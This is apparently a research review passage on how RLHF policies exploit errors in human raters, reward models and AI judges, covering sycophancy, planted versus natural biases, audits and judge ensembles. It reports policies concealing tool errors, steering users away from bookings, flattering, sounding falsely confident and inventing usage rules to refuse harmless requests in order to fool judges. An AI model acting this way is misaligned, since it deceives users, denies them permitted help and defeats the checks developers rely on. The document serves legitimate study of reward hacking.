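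In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtle cases, even though the researchers had shown it the tool's errors and told it that hiding them counted as deception. The policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the policy became harmful anyway. The blog post suggests that the policy extrapolated. If slightly encouraging replies consistently beat neutral ones, a policy may learn to encourage strongly, even though no strongly encouraging reply survived the filter. That would make filtering much less useful, since developers would also have to correct small differences between acceptable answers.

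GPT-4o-mini served as the filter and also graded most of the results, so a policy that had learned to get past the filter might have looked safer than it was.

### What standard evaluations missed

The researchers tested the trained policies for sycophancy and toxic language. One sycophancy test used 1,070 quiz questions and the other used 210 requests for feedback on a piece of work, each with and without a hint of the user's opinion. The toxicity test used 400 unfinished sentences, with 25 completions of each. Training on gameable feedback often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

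Adding safety data improved the therapy policy's benchmark scores without making its advice much less harmful, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the added data had solved the problem.

None of this is surprising if the policy behaves badly only when it sees a cue, because quiz questions don't contain one. In the comments on their blog post, the researchers guessed that adding the gullible traits to the benchmark prompts would produce much worse scores. The benchmarks date from 2020 and 2023, and the result is weak evidence about private evaluations in 2026. But a newer test would still have to include the cue, and with a naturally occurring error it's possible that nobody knows what the cue is. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the policy's outputs on the prompts used in training, which only the developer can do.

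### Random and systematic label errors

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

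Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, both at random. The average training signal then shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With rates of 20% and 10%, the signal keeps 70% of its strength and still favors correct answers. Training favors wrong answers only when the two rates add up to more than 100%.

Reward models tolerate random errors in much the same way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes training one on human ratings with some of the labels replaced by random ones. With 25% random labels, it scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, close to its score with clean labels. It scored 75.7% with 50% random labels and 53.2% with 100%, about what guessing would give. A consistent shift in the ratings did almost no damage, so a systematic error does harm only if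 it favors some answers over others.

Feedback errors that favor particular answers can have a large effect even when they make up a small share of the data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that when 10% of 2,000 feedback examples consistently favored a falsehood, a 7-billion-parameter model chose it in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The other 90% of the examples did little to prevent this because they were about other topics.

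The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide, because the preference on each subject depends on the share of wrong labels within that subject. If 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, scattered errors weaken the preference for truth by about a fifth everywhere. If the errors all fall on one subject that makes up 10% of the data, they reverse the preference on that subject and leave the rest intact. Krestnikov saw something similar in small models that learned from text without a judge. The models preferred a consistent false rule to the truth in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%.

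The reliability of a reward for deception matters as well as its frequency. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training with a checker that accepted any wrong answer containing a trigger such as the word "python". When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and one run began to fail and then partly recovered. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it at all, probably because correct answers always earned the reward. On problems the policy could usually solve, an honest attempt therefore earned the reward more often than the trigger did. The planted users in the therapy setting rewarded bad advice consistently. If real users who like bad advice reward it only some of the time, a policy might never learn to give it, at least where honest answers also earn good ratings.

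Human errors probably fall somewhere between random and systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can bias many of them in the same direction on certain kinds of prompts, which more data would not fix.

### Adding tasks that a program can check

Tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, also have errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that engineers can often repair a faulty checker, whereas wrong answers in the answer key tend to persist. But flattery doesn't affect a checker, so it seems plausible that a large share of checkable tasks would keep a policy honest.

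Nobody appears to have tested this by varying the share of checkable tasks and measuring deception on the judged ones. The safety-data result is a reason for doubt, because a mathematics problem resembles a therapy conversation even less than a safety example does. But what a policy learns in one setting can carry over to another. Williams and colleagues found that a policy trained only to give action advice consistently lied about bookings when they moved it to the booking setting. Honesty might carry over too, although training on 75% safety data had little effect.

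Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest to a production test of mixed rewards. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, hearts made up only 9% of the total weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0%. At 0.3, it reached 2.8%, and the helpfulness score was 16% lower than without hearts. The other rewards may have restrained the farewells less than their weights suggest, because each reward had its own set of prompts and the helpfulness judge never scored the replies that were rewarded for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the same reply also scores well on helpfulness. A policy could then no longer gain reward for hearts with a reply that scores poorly on helpfulness, though it could still exploit any mistake that both judges make.

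## Audits: the errors that human raters and reward models make

People who plant an error in a judge know its size because they chose it. A naturally occurring error has to be measured, usually by collecting the judge's verdicts on existing answers without training a policy. This kind of audit needs its own standard for the right verdict. It can establish which way a judge leans and how strongly, but not what a policy would learn from that lean.

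### How often raters agree

The easiest way to check a rater's judgments is to compare them with another rater's. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a dataset in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement about law and science than about the arts and daily life. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, and all three picked the same one for 39% of samples, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled the same conversation turns and all agreed on about a quarter of them.

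Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some defended the rejected answer in detail. This suggests that many of these preferences are weak. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because ordinary pipelines don't swap people's choices, and the page gave participants no second answer for comparison. The same people matched the existing labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data only 56.1% of the time.

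To turn agreement into an error rate, suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that each rater picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The experts' 71.4% corresponds to $q$ = 83%, or about one mistake in six. Wu's 56.1% corresponds to about one in three. These figures are too high if some pairs have no better answer, which is surely the case for poems and probably for many research reports. They are too low if raters make the same mistakes, since three people who believe the same myth agree perfectly. (Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving evaluators questions with known answers.)

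Comparing lay raters with experts can expose some mistakes that lay raters share. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It replied to each post with no persona, as a friend, and as a therapist. As a friend, it more often endorsed the writer's own account of what had gone wrong and who was to blame. Lay raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators had both identified, and wrongly flagged 14% of the other replies.

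Those lay raters had been looking for endorsement. When they instead rated how helpful and desirable the replies were, they scored the three personas about the same, so ordinary preference data from them would barely discourage endorsement. Two AI judges with a written rubric agreed substantially with the clinicians, which counts in favor of AI judges. But an endorsement isn't necessarily false. The writer may have been right about the quarrel, and neither the raters nor the clinicians heard the other side.

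### What raters reward besides truth

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early study of what raters reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and used these comparisons to predict which answer the rater had chosen. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

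"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports a test of 266 misconceptions on crowdworkers who had no internet access. The crowdworkers usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to an answer that endorsed it, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The endorsing answers were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a preference model. The preference model used to train Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to an explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It preferred the endorsement to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time overall, which may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement.

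*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most thorough recent measurement. An AI grader scored answers from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user) in three datasets of human choices. The choices in HH-RLHF come from crowdworkers playing users, those in Chatbot Arena from real users comparing chatbots, and those in Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The last column of the table below excludes ties.

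| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's win rate when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates correspond to reward gaps of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.10. At β = 5, these gaps would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 6, 6 and 1.6, compared with 148 for a planted gap of 1. The conversion is rough because the more agreeable answers may also have been better written or more useful.

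Agreeing with a user who is right isn't an error. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall margin doubled in Chatbot Arena and fell by three quarters in HH-RLHF. A single figure for the human bias toward agreement would be misleading, because the margin seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

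Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people like flattery. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. Hahm and colleagues produced this effect when their reward model learned to favor a word that merely accompanied good answers.

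### Whether raters drift

A planted error stays the same throughout a run, but a person's judgment might change over a shift or a year. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to look for such changes. Suppose a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring some kind of answer by $\delta$. The overall preference then shifts by $f\delta$. If $f$ is a fifth and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward gap grows by about 0.12.

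Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material may also shift together. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate, but not larger.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the proposal on data. The audit would look for rater preferences that drift within a session or change after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for the subject of the prompt, the model version and changes to the instructions. The most direct prediction is that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they prefer unconditional validation. Testing this requires records of individual raters, which only developers and their contractors hold. Most of the existing evidence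 of strain comes from content moderation, which is a different job from comparing chatbot answers.

### How label errors reach a reward model

Wu also planted errors in the labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a share of HH-RLHF pairs before training reward models. The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% random swaps for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The arithmetic for random errors predicts halving at 25%. At 10% swaps, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer watching accuracy would probably not have noticed the errors.

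The effect of labeling errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled, as well as on these totals. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swapping the clearest pairs reversed 23% of the smaller model's preferences, while swapping the closest calls reversed 40%, nearly as many as randomly swapping half the labels. Human raters' mistakes presumably cluster among close calls too.

The reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information about what anyone preferred. A reward model can therefore develop a bias toward long answers without learning it from raters or an experimenter, and an audit of the raters alone would miss it.

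### The paired-answer audit

Longer answers often contain more information, and agreeable ones are often correct, so a correlation between a feature and a score doesn't show that the judge is rewarding the feature. A paired-answer audit tries to separate the two by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the content fixed, and comparing the scores. For $n$ prompts, the average effect of the feature is

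$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{with}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite added the feature, for example by turning prose into a list, and the second removed it from the first rewrite. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any polish the rewriter added would appear in both.

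One audit tested four public reward models and three prompted AI judges for bias toward length, list structure, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness, using 100 queries for each feature. Three people also judged every pair of responses. The reward models scored the structured response higher 89.5% of the time and the longer response higher 60.1% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The conflict rate for structure was only about 15%, because people liked the lists too.

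On average, adding a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference but at +0.36 with the reward models' preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of this to the reward models' training data. In that data, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of two answers was a list, and chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The reward models apparently amplified these slight preferences into strong ones. For flattering agreement, people were split about evenly and the reward models were close to them, but the prompted AI judges preferred the flattering version 75–85% of the time.

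These percentages are imperfect measures of the size of a bias. They count how often the altered answer wins but not by how much, and the effect of training depends on the margin. When people are nearly split, the majority vote of three people is close to random, so even an excellent judge would often disagree with it. It is also hard to make an answer vaguer without removing information, so the content is only approximately fixed in that test.

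### Agreement, hedging and length in recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five public reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. For each model, they selected questions on which it scored the right answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user and checked which answer the model preferred.

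| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The alarming rates in the first column are broadly consistent with the 30–40% of prompts on which Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favored agreement. Every model had already picked the right answer without a suggestion, so the second column should read 100%. A *correct* suggestion lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 40 percentage points, so some of what looks like deference in that model must be instability. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of deference, because it almost always follows a correct suggestion and follows a wrong one more than half the time.

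The hedging result is especially relevant to deception. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a policy against such a judge would reward it for sounding sure whether or not it is. Sounding sure when it isn't would misrepresent its confidence, even if every factual claim were true.

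The direction of length bias varied between reward models. On school mathematics problems, the older DeBERTa model favored long answers, while several newer models gave correct answers lower scores for being long and sometimes preferred a short wrong one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. An experiment that planted the familiar bias toward long answers would have predicted the wrong direction for these newer models.

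To reduce the biases, Fein and colleagues subtracted a direction from the reward model's internal activations. For hedging, the direction is the average activation for hedged answers minus the average for direct ones. Subtracting these directions reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer order, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 hardly changed. The method did not work for agreement, where weakening the models' tendency to agree with mistaken users also weakened their tendency to agree with correct ones, or had other harmful effects.

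### Biases found without a prior list

An auditor can only test for the features on the list, and a production judge may well have faults that nobody thought to include. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose explanations for why a reward model had scored one answer above another. To check an explanation, they added the behavior it named to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. Across three reward models, 38–48% of the trained language model's explanations passed.

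From just 50 pairs scored by one reward model, they identified six candidate biases:

- padding the answer with repetition
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- adding related uses that nobody asked about
- using more decisive wording
- giving precise figures for uncertainty

Probably no one would have predicted the last of these biases, since a calibrated estimate is usually good. But in the example, the rewritten answer claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" in a forecast, and nothing in the question supports that figure. A policy rewarded for such phrases could learn to fabricate signs that it had been careful. He et al. give no effect size for any of the six biases, and an AI model helped decide which behaviors were unrelated to quality.

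Fine-tuning the reward model on examples that counteract the six biases raised its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases.

*UNMASK* (2026) searched the labels of RewardBench2 instead of a model's scores. It describes surface cues in five of the benchmark's six parts, mostly length, list items and formatting. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. That cue is presumably accurate there, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. It would be a problem if a reward model also applied the cue to harmless requests.

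### Judges and answers from related models

AI judges may also favor answers that resemble their own. Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. Fein and colleagues also looked at style more generally. For 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, they calculated how characteristic each answer was of ten particular models and compared this with the reward. They found that resembling a particular model's style could raise or lower the score. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was only about 0.1, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which would account for 4–16% of the variation in reward rankings.

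This kind of favoritism matters most when a judge compares answers from different models, as on a leaderboard or when a developer mixes several models' answers in the training data. During reinforcement learning, all the answers to a prompt usually come from one policy, so a bonus for that policy's style would largely cancel out. The judge would still prefer the policy's more typical answers to its less typical ones. That could make the policy more repetitive, but it would favor falsehood only if the typical answers were more often false.

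AI judges can also abandon their choices under social pressure. Wu had 15 language models pick the better of two answers, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six did so 4–33% of the time. Under explicit social pressure, the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time. During training, the policy writes the text that the judge reads, so it could in principle learn to apply such pressure itself.

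### Planted and natural errors compared

In the table below, "measured" includes properties that experimenters set themselves and therefore know.

| Property | Planted errors | Naturally occurring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Half the scoring scale in CHERRL, and up to all of it for fruit (measured) | Usually modest in people, with implied gaps of 0.1–0.36 for agreement; larger in some reward models (measured) |
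| Consistency | Same direction nearly every time (measured) | Direction varies with the dataset, the subject and the judge (measured) |
| Breadth | One subject or one feature (measured) | Many features of style at once (measured); mistakes on many factual subjects (assumed) |
| Correlation with quality | Close to zero or negative (measured) | Often positive, as with agreement when the user is right (measured) |
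| Visibility to the policy | Plain from the question or the answer (measured) | Plain for style, but perhaps not for factual mistakes (assumed) |
| Change over time | None during a run (measured) | Some, as raters tire and developers revise their judges (assumed) |

The difference in size is the main reason to think that planted results overstate the production effect, because the effect on the odds grows exponentially with the reward gap. The numbers are not strictly comparable, since reward scales and optimization pressure differ between systems. Differences in consistency also point to an overstatement, because errors that favor different answers on similar prompts partly cancel. Low visibility in production would make planted experiments overstate *lying* in particular, since a policy that shares its judge's misconception isn't lying when it repeats it.

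If large models behave like Li and colleagues' tiny network, breadth makes planted-bias experiments understate the effect. Correlation with quality also suggests that they understate it, because a feature that accompanies good answers is harder to stop rewarding without some drawback, as Fein and colleagues found with agreement.

If a judge's mistakes shift every few weeks, a policy may not have time to learn them. But if the judge trains alongside the policy, its mistakes might come to favor whatever the policy already does.

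## Unplanted errors in AI judges, and whether ensembles remove them

An audit scores answers that already exist, so it can't show which of a judge's errors a policy would learn to exploit in training. To find out, researchers have to train a policy against a judge whose errors nobody planted, then check the policy's answers with a more reliable grader. Human experts are too slow and expensive to grade every stage of a long run, so the grader is usually a stronger model.

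### The reference-judge design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) began this line of work at OpenAI with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human raters, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized policies against the small models while the reference also scored the policies' answers. The small models' errors came from their limited size and data, and nobody chose them in advance.

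The proxy reward kept rising, while the reference reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fit the reference reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Under best-of-N, the reference reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the whole gain has disappeared by twice that distance, $d = a/b$. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences,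 without a reward model.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores stop tracking the reference. If the proxy were instead true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of quality on average. Progress would be slower than it looked but would never reverse. CHERRL's bonus is worth the same throughout training, so it can't reproduce errors that appear only after the policy has moved a long way.

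In this design, the reference model's output still counts as the truth. Real raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be right, and Gao and colleagues say this mismatch between labels and intentions is the main thing their setup leaves out. The omission is serious for anyone studying deception, because a plausible falsehood that fools raters is an error in the labels, and here the labels are correct by definition. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the trends might not hold for stronger ones.

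### A reference that the policy could fool

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to newer AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train judges based on Qwen3, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, the *reasoning* judges, wrote out an analysis first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the reference's analyses, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores.

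Liu and colleagues then trained three small open models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, usually without a drift penalty. The reference graded the results on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies again eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they had trained against, while their reference scores fell. A larger judge delayed this decline and raised the peak reference score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did adding a drift penalty.

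With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for a short essay on good habits, it made up a usage rule forbidding such essays, cited the rule, and added remarks approving its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. The reference treated the justification as valid and gave high scores. The judge's instructions already included warnings against manipulation, and further warnings aimed at this trick didn't help.

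The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and which judges Arena-Hard by comparing answers in pairs. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but 39.1% on the harder general prompts. A policy trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It had learned to invent requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real. The two policies that started from Qwen models and trained against the scoring judges did less well on this benchmark, so what they learned was less general.

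The invented rules and requirements are false, and no experimenter planted the weakness in the judge that rewarded them. This is therefore better evidence than the fruit experiment that a policy can learn to say false things from a judge's natural errors. It is weaker evidence of lying, because nobody tested what the policy took to be true. The falsehoods also misled only the judge. Somebody who wanted an essay would see an absurd refusal, and a developer who read a few outputs would stop the run. A subtler trick with the same effect on the scores might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

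A judge's agreement with the reference on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference | Final policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria written by the reference | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
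| 4B, reasoning, imitated the reference's analyses first | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the reference's analyses first | 89.3 | Very high |

Imitating the reference's analyses seems to have made the difference. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that detailed supervision makes better judges. But a judge that has learned to reason like the reference may also have learned to make the same errors, and their data don't rule this out. A policy that finds a way to fool the judge could then fool the reference too, and the high scores would reflect shared weaknesses as much as good judging.

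In planted-bias experiments, a falling reference score is good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising score doesn't rule it out. This applies to CHERRL, whose reference is the same AI judge without the bonus. Using a different kind of reference helps, as does reading the answers.

### Ensembles of judges

Liu and colleagues suggest several remedies, including an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of multiple judges. If the judges make different mistakes, an answer that one judge overrates should get more accurate scores from the rest.

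Early results were promising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a reference model, like Gao and colleagues, and an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization under best-of-N when a quarter of the labels were noisy. Two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, avoided it, though under reinforcement learning they also needed a small drift penalty.

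Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion using human preference data. They trained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Much of each model's error was therefore specific to that model, and averaging can reduce that kind of error.

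Ensembles reduced these errors. In summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five models that differed only in their fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

Some exploits scored well with every reward model in the ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality. When the goal was factual consistency, they became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues think that the reward models all extrapolated in the same mistaken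 way once the policy's outputs no longer resembled their training data.

The larger reward model used as a reference had learned from the same preference data as the judges. Using PaLM 2 as the reference instead, a general language model that had not seen those data, revealed more reward hacking.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics without giving it the answers. They asked an AI judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "yes" as the reward. With Qwen3-4B judging its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. But when they trained well past that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to pad its solutions with empty assurances and repeat its final answer. A panel of judge models from four developers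 did no better at preventing this collapse.

Averaging the judgments of Qwen3-4B and three fixed models, from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned templates that led most of the judges to accept wrong solutions.

Judges on a panel can also share the error of penalizing correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and that this effect persists with a jury of judges. The errors that generalized were wrongful rejections that followed a pattern, which fits the earlier distinction between systematic and random errors.

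### How much averaging can remove

A short calculation shows why these ensembles helped but did not solve the problem. Suppose $J$ judges score an answer, and judge $j$ makes an error $e_j$. Each error has variance $\sigma^2$ across answers, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error $\bar{e}$ is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $J(J-1)$ covariances, which average $\rho\sigma^2$. So

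$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

If the judges' errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five cuts it only to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$ of its former value, as much as $1/0.68 \approx 1.5$ independent judges would. Adding more judges hardly helps. The variance can never fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, so at this correlation a thousand judges reduce it less than 1.7 independent ones would.

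Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to best-of-N. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected amount by which the judges overrate the selected answer, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e})\,\ln N}$$

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 lower this limit by about 18%. But the limit grows with N, so choosing from more answers can cancel the improvement. One judge choosing from 16 answers has the same limit as the five-judge panel choosing from 59. If the errors have heavy tails, like those Kwa and colleagues worry about, the formula doesn't apply and the overrating can be much worse.

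In a test on real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 judges. They also had five judges choose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct solution 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. More sophisticated ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than the plain average. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so the gain may differ for better models.

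### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

A developer can catch an exploit by watching for answers on which the judges disagree, if only some of the judges make the error being exploited. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against a single reward model, that model's scores for the policy's answers agreed less and less with the other models' scores.

An error that all the judges share leaves no such trace. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab show that

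$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The shared part has disappeared from the second formula, because adding the same amount to every score moves the mean and leaves the distances unchanged. Judges can therefore disagree a lot while their average is quite accurate, or agree closely while they are all wrong.

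No statistic calculated from the judges' scores alone can distinguish an error that all the judges share from a real difference in quality. Suppose four judges give an answer 7, 7, 8 and 8. Its true quality might be 7.5, with each judge off by half a point. It might also be 3, with all four judges overrating it by 4.5 points on top of the same half-point differences. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result for shared errors that vary from answer to answer, the kind that affects what a policy learns.

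### What an outside check adds

Detecting an error shared by the whole panel requires a measure of quality from outside it. A correct answer key is ideal. A stronger judge can be used instead, but it makes mistakes of its own, and these look exactly like shared errors in the panel. If the stronger judge underrates an answer by a point, the whole panel appears to overrate that answer by a point.

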